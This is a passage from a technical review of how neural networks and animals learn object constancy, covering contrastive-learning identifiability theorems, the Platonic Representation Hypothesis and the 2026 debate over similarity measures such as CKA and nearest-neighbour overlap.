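The usual tests measure category recognition more than constancy. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), which trained its video encoder on 194 hours of recordings from one child, describes two of them. Labeled-S has 58,000 frames from that same child's recordings, sorted into 26 classes. A model can do well on it by recognising things in the places where the child usually saw them. Toybox has videos of 360 toys from 12 categories undergoing various transformations. The study used it to test whether a model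 could name the category or the transformation. The same videos could test constancy if researchers trained a probe to recognise a particular toy in some transformations and then tested it on the others.

Even with better tests, these recordings could not explain the earliest constancies, because SAYCam begins when the children are about six months old and Slater found size and shape constancy in babies less than a week old. By six months, infants also control their gaze and reach for things, so the video reflects what they have learned to look at.

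### Learning rules that are sufficient

If a model learns an ability from an animal's experience, that experience contains enough information for at least one kind of learner. This matters because people had argued from intuition that a chick could not learn so much from one object. The chick may still learn in a different way. Pandey and colleagues similarly say that their ingredients are sufficient for shape perception but may not be necessary.

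Transformers and convolutional networks, with and without temporal learning, all recognised new views about as well as the chicks did, so the test can't identify the chick's own method. The models may also pass without representing the whole object. The 2024 study acknowledges that both chicks and networks could rely on features of one part of the object, or even on two-dimensional features of the image.

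Experiments in which chicks fail would distinguish the models better. Chicks raised with a line drawing never learned to recognise the object, and chicks raised with a fast-turning object learned poorly. A model of the chick should fail in the same conditions, but there is no obvious reason why a network that ignores the order of its images would do worse when the object turns faster. Temporal learning has a harder time explaining the chicks that still expected hidden objects to persist after thousands of events in which the objects did not. A network that learns only from which views follow one another should have learned to expect the objects not to persist.

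Temporal learning might also produce the wrong result for size constancy. The virtual object was always the same size, so the agent never had to tell a small, near object from a large, distant one. As the agent approaches the object, its image grows, and the loss pulls together the network's representations of successive frames. Like training on enlarged crops, this could teach the network to ignore real differences in size. Researchers could test this by showing a larger version of the familiar object on the virtual screen, and could run the same test with chicks.

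## What theory says a shared training signal can guarantee

Wood's group showed that a simple training rule can give a network some of a chick's invariances. Theorists have tried to prove what a learner trained with such rules must encode. Their results guarantee more similarity between learners than one might expect, but their assumptions exclude much of what makes constancy difficult.

### One invariance, two mechanisms

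Suppose every 10 cm cube in a house is covered in cork and every 20 cm cube in felt. One system works out a cube's size by estimating its distance and multiplying that by its visual angle. Another ignores distance, recognises the material and looks up the size that goes with it.

| Scene | Visual angle (radians) | Distance × angle | Lookup from texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm cork cube at 1 m | 0.1 | 10 cm | 10 cm |
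| 10 cm cork cube at 2 m | 0.05 | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 20 cm felt cube at 2 m | 0.1 | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| 20 cm cork cube at 2 m | 0.1 | 20 cm | 10 cm |
| 20 cm cork cube at 4 m | 0.05 | 20 cm | 10 cm |

Both systems always give the correct size for the house's own cubes, so both would score 1 on Brunswik's ratio. Their answers differ only when someone covers a 20 cm cube with cork. The lookup system's answer is then wrong, but it stays the same as the cube moves away, so it is as invariant as the other system's. An experimenter can tell the two systems apart only by comparing their answers with the cube's true size, or by disturbing the distance cues and seeing which system's answer changes.

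Training on more of the house's cubes would not favour either mechanism, because neither makes errors on them. Which one a learner acquires would depend on its architecture and on which is easier to learn. The lookup system is plausible, since object recognition alone could explain why the late layers of Lu and Golomb's networks reflected real-world size.

### Recovering the variables behind an image

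Theorists call the quantities that produced an image, such as an object's size and distance, its *latent variables*. These are *identifiable* if training can recover them, apart from harmless differences such as the choice of units. Latent variables are not identifiable in general. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that training can't recover them from unrelated single observations if the process that generates the observations may be any nonlinear function.

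Pairs of related images provide more information than unpaired images. *Contrastive learning*, which includes SimCLR and the temporal loss used on images from the chick's chamber, trains a model to give paired images similar embeddings and other images dissimilar ones. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* that this training can recover the latent variables almost completely.

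Their main theorem treats the latent variables of an image as an arrow z of length 1. It assumes that:

- different arrows always produce different images
- all directions are equally common
- the arrows z and z′ behind a pair of images tend to be close, with a probability proportional to exp(κ z·z′), where a larger κ means closer pairs.

The contrastive loss also implies a probability for each pair, proportional to exp(f(x)·f(x′)/τ), where f(x) is the embedding and τ is the temperature. With unlimited comparison images, the loss is smallest when this probability matches the true one. The dot products of the embeddings must then equal those of the latent vectors, up to a constant factor. Only rotations and reflections preserve all dot products, so the embeddings must be a rotated or mirrored copy of the latent vectors, possibly rescaled.

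For example, suppose a die sits on a turntable, and each training pair shows it at two angles a few degrees apart. The best possible encoder represents the die's angle as an arrow that turns by the same amount as the die. Two such encoders could differ only in which orientation of the die corresponds to zero and in whether the arrow turns in the same direction as the die.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem by scrambling ten latent variables with a random network. A linear readout of the trained embeddings explained 99.4 per cent of the variation in the true variables, compared with 67.0 per cent for a linear readout of the scrambled data. In most of the other tests, which broke one or more of the assumptions, the figure was still at least 98 per cent. It fell sharply when the overall spread of the variables was smaller than the spread within a pair, because paired images were then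 no more alike than random ones.

A rotation can mix variables, so a network might encode the sum and difference of size and distance instead of each separately. A linear probe could still recover the size, but an experimenter who changed one number in the embedding would alter both size and distance. Recovering each variable separately requires stronger assumptions. When some of those assumptions did not hold, the correlation between individual recovered variables and the true ones fell to between 44 and 60 per cent.

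For size constancy, the most doubtful assumption is that different latent variables always produce different images, since a small, near cube and a large, distant one can look the same to one eye. The theorem therefore applies only where other cues, such as the floor or the view from a second eye, make size and distance recoverable. It shows that a learner can recover them from such images, but not that ordinary images contain enough cues.

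### Why the choice of pairs matters

In the turntable example, the embedding keeps the viewpoint. Von Kügelgen and colleagues studied the case in which learning discards it. They divide the latent variables into *content*, which is identical in both members of every pair, and *style*, which can change. Their encoder minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x)),

where g(x) and g(x′) are the embeddings of a pair. The first term is the average squared distance between them, and it penalises the encoder for including anything that changes within pairs. H is the entropy, which measures how widely the embeddings spread out, so the second term penalises the encoder for leaving out anything that the pairs share. The theorem is that the best encoder captures all of the content and nothing else, up to an invertible transformation.

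This requires the embedding to have exactly as many numbers as content variables. A larger embedding can reduce the loss by also encoding style, which may be one reason Ding could recover viewing direction from so many networks.

The theorem implies that the choice of pairs determines what a learner will treat as the same object. In the cork and felt house it would have these consequences, provided that the images contain enough information:

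| The two images in a pair show | Encoder keeps | Encoder discards |
|---|---|---|
| One cube from two sides | Size, material, shape | Viewpoint |
| One cube at two distances | Size, material, shape | Distance, size in the picture |
| A photograph and an enlarged crop of it | Material, shape | Size in the picture |
| Two cubes of different sizes and materials | Shape | Size, material |
| A cork cube and the cork ball that replaces it | Material | Shape |

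The last row corresponds to the monkey experiment in which one object replaced another during an eye movement. The mathematics applies equally to real objects and false pairings. Two learners that receive the same pairs will learn the same content, whether it describes an object, a category or a false pairing set up by an experimenter.

In practice, a learner may keep less than the theorem guarantees. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained networks on computer renderings of seven kinds of object. When each pair consisted of two small crops of one picture, both crops shared the same object, but a linear probe could identify its kind only 14 per cent of the time, which is chance. When the researchers also distorted the colours, accuracy rose to 100 per cent. The first network had probably learned to match crops by colour, which was easier.

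### The Platonic argument

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues claim more broadly that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the paper's analogy, images and text are the shadows.

Part of the case rests on scores that measure how similarly networks arrange the same inputs. The other part is a mathematical argument about an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. In this world, each kind of observation, such as a photograph or a word, corresponds one-to-one with the events, so it loses no information.

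The argument uses a quantity called *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, which measures how much more often two things occur close together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

Suppose cups, saucers, hammers and nails each make up a quarter of events. If events were paired at random, a cup and a saucer would make up 1/16 of pairs, or 6.25 per cent. If they make up 10 per cent instead, their PMI is log(10/6.25), or 0.47. If a cup and a hammer make up 2.5 per cent, their PMI is log(2.5/6.25), or −0.92. The table of PMI values for every pair of events is the *co-occurrence kernel*.

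A contrastive learner has to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Its best guess depends on how many times more common a pair is in the first group than in the second, and the PMI is the logarithm of that ratio. Huh and colleagues show that the dot product of two embeddings therefore approaches the PMI of the two observations, plus a constant. Since each photograph and each word stands for exactly one event, a learner trained on photographs and one trained on words end up with the same kernel.

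The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but it is narrower than "a shared statistical model of reality" suggests. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that cameras and words lose information, and suggest that the information two sources share limits how closely learners can agree. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as an assumption that all observations come from one set of hidden variables, and notes that most recent methods for aligning representations implicitly assume that learning can recover those variables.

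The kernel also depends on what a learner has experienced. The things that occur together for a chick in a bare chamber differ from those that occur together for a baby at home, so the argument gives no reason to expect the two to have the same kernel. When learners do have the same kernel, it is because their training data had the same statistics, which is very close to the training-signal account.

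Most importantly for constancy, the kernel doesn't record the order of events. A film of a cube approaching and the same film played backwards produce identical co-occurrences, so a learner can't tell from the kernel whether the cube's image will grow or shrink next. Huh and colleagues say that knowing the full probabilities of events would amount to a world model, but the kernel captures only some facts about pairs of events. A learner could match the kernel perfectly and still lack the variables needed to predict what happens when an object moves.

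Learners with the same data may not learn exactly the same kernel if their objectives differ. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Plato to Aristotle* that, in a simple model, two learners with different contrastive objectives and enough data learn the same ordering of distances between inputs but not the same distances. Several of the paper's predictions failed for trained networks that did not meet the proof's conditions, so it's unclear how far this result extends.

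### What the critics accept

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similar internal arrangements don't show what the networks represent. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem*. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when a person sees a dog, but sometimes a horse in poor light causes it too. If the state means "dog", the horse case is a mistake, but correlation alone can't explain why the state doesn't mean "dog or horse in poor light" instead. The state also correlates with the light from the dog and with the image on the retina, so correlation doesn't settle whether it represents the dog itself (the distal cause) or something closer to the brain (a proximal cause).

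The cork cubes raise the same problem. When the lookup system produces "10 cm" for a 20 cm cork cube, that state could misrepresent the cube's size or correctly represent its material. Landau and Keren favour theories on which the answer depends on how the rest of the system uses the state. If the state controls how far a hand opens, and the hand then fails to fit around the cube, the state misrepresented the cube's size. On this view, researchers need to know how two networks use their embeddings before they can say that the networks represent the same property.

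In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks trained separately on text, images, sound and brain recordings share a good deal of structure, but they deny that this structure must reflect a fundamental level of reality. It could come from the methods that produce embeddings, from how human brains process information, or from the environments people live in. For example, people choose what to photograph and usually put it in the middle of the frame. Comparisons with chicks could help test whether the structure comes from human brains, since they don't select or label what a chick sees as it walks around. But the chicks in these experiments still watch objects that people designed.

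Researchers also don't agree on what the shared structure would be. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that different networks encode the same few attributes for each object but weight them differently. Two networks could then both encode that a cube is made of cork, but differ in how much this affects the cube's similarity to other things.

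Landau and Keren accept that the evidence is compatible with a more modest claim, that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. When learners train on the same kind of pairs, drawn from data with the same statistics, theory predicts part of this similarity, including which properties they will keep.

### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Another argument for convergence doesn't depend on pairs. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued in 2024 that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so two systems that succeed are more likely to resemble each other. They called this the *contravariance principle*. In the house of cubes, both systems succeed as long as every cork cube is 10 cm. Adding large cork cubes makes the task harder, and the lookup system fails.

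*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turned the idea into theorems about networks. The proofs rely on units whose response bends sharply at a threshold, or curves around it. Suppose a linear formula converts one network's activity into another's, both before and after a layer of these units. A linear formula can't remove a bend, so the bends in the two networks must match, and so must the individual units.

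The researchers measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of these units that a network of the given design needs to solve it. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80, at least 80 must have a match in the other network. Another theorem covers *minimal* networks, which have no redundant units. If a linear formula converts the final layer of one minimal network into that of another, their earlier layers match unit by unit, except in extremely rare cases. For transformers, unit-by-unit matching holds in some parts of the network but not in the running total that each layer passes to the next.

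Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. Those are demanding conditions. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that brains are minimal in this sense, or that learning avoids the rare exceptions.

A task can also be hard without involving objects. If two minimal networks learned the same arbitrary labels for a million pictures, the theorems could imply that the networks are alike, but the similarity would come from the labels. Huh and colleagues avoid this problem by considering systems that are good at many tasks, since an accurate model of the world is useful for most of them. They accept that a system built for one purpose may rely on shortcuts instead, so their argument is weaker for a goldfish that only has to tell a frog from a turtle.

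### When one agent's variables translate into another's

John Wentworth and David Lorell ask, in *Natural Latents* (2025), when two agents with different internal variables can be sure of translating between them. Let X₁ and X₂ be two photographs of one cube, taken by unrelated cameras. A variable Λ is a *natural latent* of the photographs if it meets two conditions:

- **Redundancy:** either photograph is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
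- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows Λ, one photograph gives no further information about the other.

The cube's size is a natural latent if each photograph reveals it and the photographs have nothing else in common. If both photographs also show the same unusual lighting, size fails the mediation condition. A scratch visible in only one photograph fails the redundancy condition. The researchers note that interesting natural latents usually meet the conditions only approximately.

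Translation works for a simple reason in the exact case. Suppose one agent has a redundant variable Λ, which can be calculated from either photograph, and a second agent, who assigns the same probabilities to the photographs, has a variable M that meets the mediation condition. Once M is fixed, the first photograph gives no further information about the second. If Λ could still vary, the first photograph would give further information, because it determines Λ, which is also a function of the second. So M must determine Λ. If both agents' variables meet both conditions, each can be calculated from the other.

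This theorem comes closer than the others to showing that two agents share variables for objects, because it applies however the agents learned. But it doesn't determine what those variables mean. In a house where all the cork cubes, and no others, are 10 cm wide, "cork" and "10 cm" translate into each other perfectly. The translation fails when someone brings in a larger cork cube, because the probabilities on which the agents agreed no longer hold.

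### Whether the two explanations are rivals

When two learners get similar training signals, the similarity usually comes from the world, since successive views tend to show the same object. Similar signals can therefore be how two learners acquire similar world models. Similar signals and a shared world model are competing explanations only if the signals are similar for some other reason.

The monkey experiment is compatible with this view. In the laboratory, one object regularly followed another, and an accurate model of that environment would include this fact, even though the association the neurons learned would be false for ordinary objects.

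The training signal still affects which parts of the world a learner models. Pandey and colleagues' networks grouped objects by shape when trained on videos with colour shifts, and by colour when trained on the same videos without them. Shape and colour are both real properties, so two learners can have accurate models of the same world that overlap very little.

The best evidence for a common model would come from learners whose signals, such as touch and sight, are alike only because they come from the same objects. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind who gained sight could recognise by eye the shapes they knew by touch. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis suggests that such a person could not do so at once but would learn quickly, and the researchers cite a 2011 study of children treated for blindness that found this pattern. But a child who has just gained sight can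 look at an object while holding it, which provides the paired signals that contrastive learning needs.

A stricter test would train one system only by touch and another only by sight, then use the house's ordinary cubes to fit a translation between their internal variables. If the translation still gave the right size for a 20 cm cork cube, the two systems would share a variable for size itself, not just for the material that usually goes with it.

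## Measuring how similar the representations of different systems are

Huh and colleagues claimed that networks are converging, and supported this with scores that measure how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. In 2026 several groups re-examined these scores and reached conflicting conclusions, largely because they chose different measures, test sets and baselines.

### Neighbour overlap and centred kernel alignment

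*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* measures how far two networks agree on which items are similar. Both networks process the same n items. For each item, researchers list the k others with the most similar embeddings in each network, then calculate the proportion of items that the two lists share. The score is the average of these proportions over all n items. The method can also compare an image model with a language model if each item is a photograph paired with its caption.

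Suppose the items are eight photographs, showing a cube, a brick, a mug and a bowl from the front and from the side. Two networks each represent a photograph by two numbers. The first depends on the object (0 for the cube, 3 for the brick, 20 for the mug and 23 for the bowl). The second depends on the view. It is 0 for a front view in both networks, while for a side view it is 1 in network A and 5 in network B. The distances from the front view of the cube are then:

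| Distance to | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, side view | 1 | 5 |
| Brick, front view | 3 | 3 |
| Brick, side view | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Mug or bowl, either view | 20 or more | 20 or more |

With k = 1, the nearest neighbour of the cube's front view is the cube's side view in network A, but the brick's front view in network B. The other seven photographs give the same kind of mismatch, so the overlap is 0. With k = 3, both lists contain the same three photographs, so the overlap is 1. If the test set had only the four front views, the overlap would be 1 even with k = 1, because there would be no second view of the cube.

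*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares the whole arrangement. For each network, researchers subtract the average embedding and then make a table of the dot products between every pair of items. If the entries of the two tables are a_ij and b_ij,

CKA = Σ a_ij b_ij / √(Σ a_ij² × Σ b_ij²).

This measure is the cosine similarity of the two tables, and it equals 1 when one arrangement is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other. For the eight photographs it is 0.998, because the large gap between the blocks and the vessels outweighs everything else. The two networks encode the same two variables, yet they score 0 on one measure and almost 1 on another.

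### What chance produces

If two networks have nothing in common, their neighbour lists still overlap by k/(n − 1) on average. With k = 10 and 1,000 items, that is about 1 per cent.

For CKA, the chance level also depends on the networks. Shi and colleagues give it as √(p_A p_B)/(n − 1), where n is the number of items and p_A and p_B are the networks' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions in which their embeddings vary substantially. With 1,024 items, the chance level is about 0.10 if both networks have an effective dimension of 100, and 0.39 if both have 400. Larger networks usually have longer embeddings, so their CKA can be higher for this reason alone.

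Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often try every pair and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs, so they have more chances of a high score.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by randomly shuffling which caption went with which image. They took the highest score over all pairs of layers and repeated this for many shuffles, then set a threshold c that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded. If the score s for the correctly paired images and captions is above c, the calibrated score is (s − c)/(1 − c). Otherwise it is 0.

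They applied this to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using the 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images from Huh and colleagues' study. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap with k = 10 it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to distances between nearby items showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are or on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

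However, some of the rise with width may be real. Bangachev and colleagues suggest that a network with longer embeddings can keep different attributes more separate, which reduces interference between them and makes its similarities more like another network's. In 30 models, the directions they extracted for different attributes overlapped less when the embeddings were longer.

### Larger test sets

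Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. The overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million for k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for k = 1.

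An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level for 15 million items. But Koepke and colleagues inspected the matches in the larger collections and found that most were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same picture shifted by a few pixels.

Larger collections don't always cause this fall. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared between 35 and 62 per cent of their neighbours. Overlap between vision and language models also stayed stable when k was set to 1 per cent of the items, so that it grew with the collection. Vision and language models therefore form similar broad groups, but usually differ in which items they place closest together within them.

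Koepke and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same model of car in any pose. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour for both might be whatever car is available. The same thing happened with the eight photographs when the set contained only the front views.

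The reported rise in agreement with capability also depended on k. Among a million Wikipedia items, stronger language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 when k was 10, but they did when k was 1 per cent of the items. Koepke and colleagues then tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 items. When they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge tests, agreement did not keep rising among the recent models. It partly did when they used two older measures of language ability.

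To test how much of the disagreement comes from what captions leave out, the researchers gave the language models longer descriptions of ImageNet pictures, up to 500 words each. They measured agreement by *representational similarity analysis*, which correlates two networks' rankings of all the distances between items. Agreement improved as descriptions grew to about 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. Pairs of vision and language models scored only 51 to 58 per cent as high as pairs of vision models.

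Within single ImageNet classes, however, the same comparison gave 77 to 85 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the representations differ mainly in fine detail, though the two percentages are relative to different ceilings. The evidence from nearest neighbours is clearer.

### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied to Gröger and colleagues in September. It pointed out that neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference could explain the contrast that Gröger and colleagues found.

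To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counted how many links two networks' trees have in common. They also made stricter versions of both measures, in which a shared link counts for less when its lengths differ:

w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ).

Here d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two networks, each relative to that network's larger distances, and τ sets the tolerance. If one length is twice the other, the link's weight is 0.5 when τ = 1 and practically zero when τ = 0.01.

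Using Gröger's calibration, they found that agreement about which items are linked generally rose with capability, for both neighbours and trees. When they required distances to match more closely, agreement was weaker and rose less with capability. They conclude that networks converge on relations at both scales and much less on geometry.

In October, Shi and colleagues questioned how global the tree measure is. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In 136 pairings of vision and language models, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links shared by the two models' trees. In almost every pairing, the trees shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but the researchers could not establish that the number rose with model size. The tree results therefore add little evidence of global convergence beyond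 what neighbour overlap already showed.

### Objections to the fixed k and the calibration

Shi and colleagues also questioned the interpretation of the two earlier results. An item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, so comparing a fixed number of neighbours, k, tests agreement about finer differences. With k = 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the sets grew from 256 to 16,384 photographs. When k = 10 and k = 100 were the same fraction of their respective sets, the medians were within 4 per cent of each other, whatever the sizes of the sets.

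They conclude that the collapse comes at least partly from this change of scale. That is a good reason not to compare scores from sets of different sizes, but it doesn't contradict Koepke and colleagues, who had also found stable scores at a fixed fraction. It also doesn't make the fine disagreement unimportant. By Shi and colleagues' median slopes, making the set 64 times as large cuts the overlap between vision and language models by about 91 per cent. The overlap falls by about 58 per cent for two vision models and 4 per cent for two copies of one language model trained from different random starts, so some networks can evidently agree about fine differences.

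The objection to calibration concerns the search over layers. If the highest CKA is 0.30 for a small language model and 0.35 for a large one, and the thresholds from shuffled data are 0.10 and 0.20, the calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.19, so the small model now ranks higher. Shi and colleagues showed that the threshold closely follows the largest chance level among all the layers, which may come from a different layer than the highest real score. The table shows how CKA correlated with size in four families of language models, averaged over vision models.

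| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the researchers instead calibrated scores at one fixed layer, the middle or final one, the trend went in the same direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

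Their own results also call for caution about any trend. In LLaMA-1, the trend also reversed when they calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum, although they had predicted it would not. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each have only three sizes in the test, too few for a reliable correlation. Preprocessing mattered even more. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values in the embeddings before comparing them. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step at the middle layer, the BLOOMZ correlations with size changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. A trend that a routine preprocessing step can reverse is weak evidence that networks become more alike as they grow. There is much stronger evidence that vision and language models agree on broad groups more than would be expected by chance.

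### Objective, data and architecture

If similar training signals make networks alike, networks with the same objective or data should be more alike than networks with the same architecture. Ciernik and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, using 64 vision models and 23 sets of images. They calculated the CKA of every pair of models on each set, then checked whether the pairs that were most alike on one set, such as one of flowers, were also most alike on another.

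The average correlation between sets was 0.756, so the order was fairly stable. It was most stable for pairs of self-supervised models and least stable when an image-text model was paired with a classifier trained on labels. Architecture made little difference, and model size had a small effect. The image-text models, such as CLIP, were the most alike overall.

Consistency does not imply similarity, though, since two models can be consistently unlike each other on every set of images. The models' training objectives also varied with their training data. Only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, had learned from labels. The apparent effect of the objective may therefore be partly due to the data.

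Ciernik and colleagues also found many pairs of models that were both accurate on ImageNet but represented its pictures differently. On narrower datasets, such as pictures of flowers, accurate models usually had similar representations. They suggest that networks can classify varied scenes in several ways, because they can use the background as well as the object. The ImageNet result is a problem for the argument that hard tasks force networks to converge, unless classifying ImageNet pictures isn't hard enough.

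The similarity between models' representations of an item also depends on how much data there is about it. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models and found that their representations were more similar for common words than for rare ones. Subtracting each model's average embedding consistently increased the similarity, so part of the measured difference between models is a simple offset.

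In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a model's representation recur in other models. They gave 162 vision models 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. They broke down each model's pattern of similarities between photographs into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a score. A dimension is *universal* to the extent that other models have one with similar scores, after a correction for chance. The highest universality was 0.54, whereas repeated analyses of a single model typically gave 0.84.

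They then compared models that differed in only one respect. Among 64 networks trained to classify ImageNet pictures, architecture had no significant effect. Among networks with the same architecture and training pictures but different tasks, the type of task accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation. Recognising objects and scenes produced the most universal dimensions, followed by tasks about three-dimensional structure.

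Training data had a mixed effect. Training on ImageNet-21k gave no more universal dimensions than training on ordinary ImageNet. But in a small comparison of four otherwise similar models, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

Mahner and colleagues conclude that none of architecture, objective or data explains universality. Their results support this conclusion best for architecture. Some of their tests of objectives, such as a comparison of nine models trained with images alone, with captions or with both, were too small to detect a moderate effect. The remaining differences in objective may matter less among networks trained on broad collections of everyday photographs, but that could be because these networks already have similar training signals.

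### Dimensions shared with brains

In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues used a large set of vision models to study which features of a network make it resemble the human visual system. Mahner and colleagues, who took most of their models from that study, list it among studies in which training data and objective often mattered more than architecture. In 2025 Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner reported that dimensions shared across networks match human visual cortex better than dimensions specific to one network.

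Mahner and colleagues found the same with recordings from inferior temporal cortex in two macaques. Models with more universal dimensions predicted the monkeys' neural activity better (a correlation of 0.74 across models), and within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted it better than the other half. The pattern was similar when people chose which of three pictures seemed least similar to the others. These trials had no right answer, because all three pictures showed different things. The more universal half predicted 42 per cent of the choices and the other half 37 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

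The difference is reliable but small. Mahner and colleagues suggest that networks and brains are alike because the same visual world shaped both. But the likeness could also come from people's choices about what to photograph, as Ramidi and Scharp argued. Universality rose in eight of nine models after further training to match human judgements of similarity, which fits either explanation.

Fifty dimensions may also miss much of what brains have in common. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports that people share far more dimensions once a statistical procedure has aligned their brain responses. Many of these dimensions account for very little of the activity, so measures that emphasise the largest differences would barely detect them.

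### What the scores reveal about objects

The dimensions that networks share most mainly separate kinds of object. In the most universal tenth of Mahner's dimensions, about 78 per cent of the variation was between kinds of object, while in the least universal tenth about 71 per cent was between pictures of the same kind. Variation within a kind includes differences in viewpoint, colour and texture, as well as differences between individual objects. Two networks could therefore share a dimension for mugs without agreeing on whether two pictures show the same mug.

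Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis with ObjectNet, a set of pictures of objects in cluttered scenes and from varied viewpoints. Models with more universal dimensions in the first set generally had more in the second (a correlation of 0.81), so the ranking doesn't depend on neat, centred pictures. But this test doesn't show whether the shared dimensions stay the same when a particular object turns.

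In ordinary photographs, category, background and viewpoint also tend to go together. Aeroplanes often appear against the sky, and people usually photograph cars from the side or front at street level. Two networks can therefore place the same pictures close together even if one relies on shape and the other on background. SimCLR-TT grouped pictures by individual chair and AA-SimCLR grouped them more by viewpoint, but both might place chairs near other chairs and far from cars. A comparison using only one picture of each object might not reveal this difference.

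High alignment can even come from a shared failure of constancy. Two networks without size constancy might both place a 10 cm cube at 1 m next to a 20 cm cube at 2 m because the cubes' images are the same size, and their nearest neighbours would match perfectly. Low alignment is also ambiguous, since networks A and B shared no nearest neighbours, but a linear probe could read both the object and the view from either network.

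Monkey brains may also keep track of changes such as those in viewpoint. According to the title of a 2024 study by Yerxa and colleagues, which Mahner and colleagues cite, adding equivariance to contrastive training improves alignment with inferior temporal cortex. If so, a close match with the brain isn't evidence that a network discards information about viewpoint.

To separate these possibilities, a test set needs to show every object from every viewpoint and against every background, and also at several distances to test size constancy. The Wikipedia pictures and the photographs in Mahner's main test don't have this structure. With such a set, researchers could compare the distance between two views of one object with the distance between two objects in the same view. For the cube and the brick, the first distance is a third of the second in network A and about 1.7 times the second in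 network B, so network A groups the pictures by object and network B groups them by viewpoint.

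## Testing whether two systems share invariances or can exchange internal states

Similarity scores compare how two systems arrange a chosen set of pictures, but they don't show how either system would treat other pictures or whether it uses the arrangement for anything. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) cites studies in which such scores failed to detect changes that strongly affected a network's performance, and changed with differences that had no effect on it.

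Two other kinds of test avoid part of this problem. In one, researchers find very different images that a network treats as the same, then check whether people or other networks do too. In the other, they feed one network's internal activity into a second network and test whether the second can still do its task.

### How researchers make a model metamer

Two lights can contain different mixtures of wavelengths and still look identical, because they affect the eye's three types of colour sensor equally. Vision scientists call such pairs *metamers*. A *model metamer* is an image that researchers synthesise so that a model responds to it as it does to a given natural image, though the two may look different to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them in five steps:

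1. Give the network a photograph and record the activity A at one layer.
2. Give it an image of random noise and record the activity A′ at the same layer.
3. Work out which small changes to the noise image's pixels would most reduce the mismatch, ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, and make them, leaving the network's weights alone.
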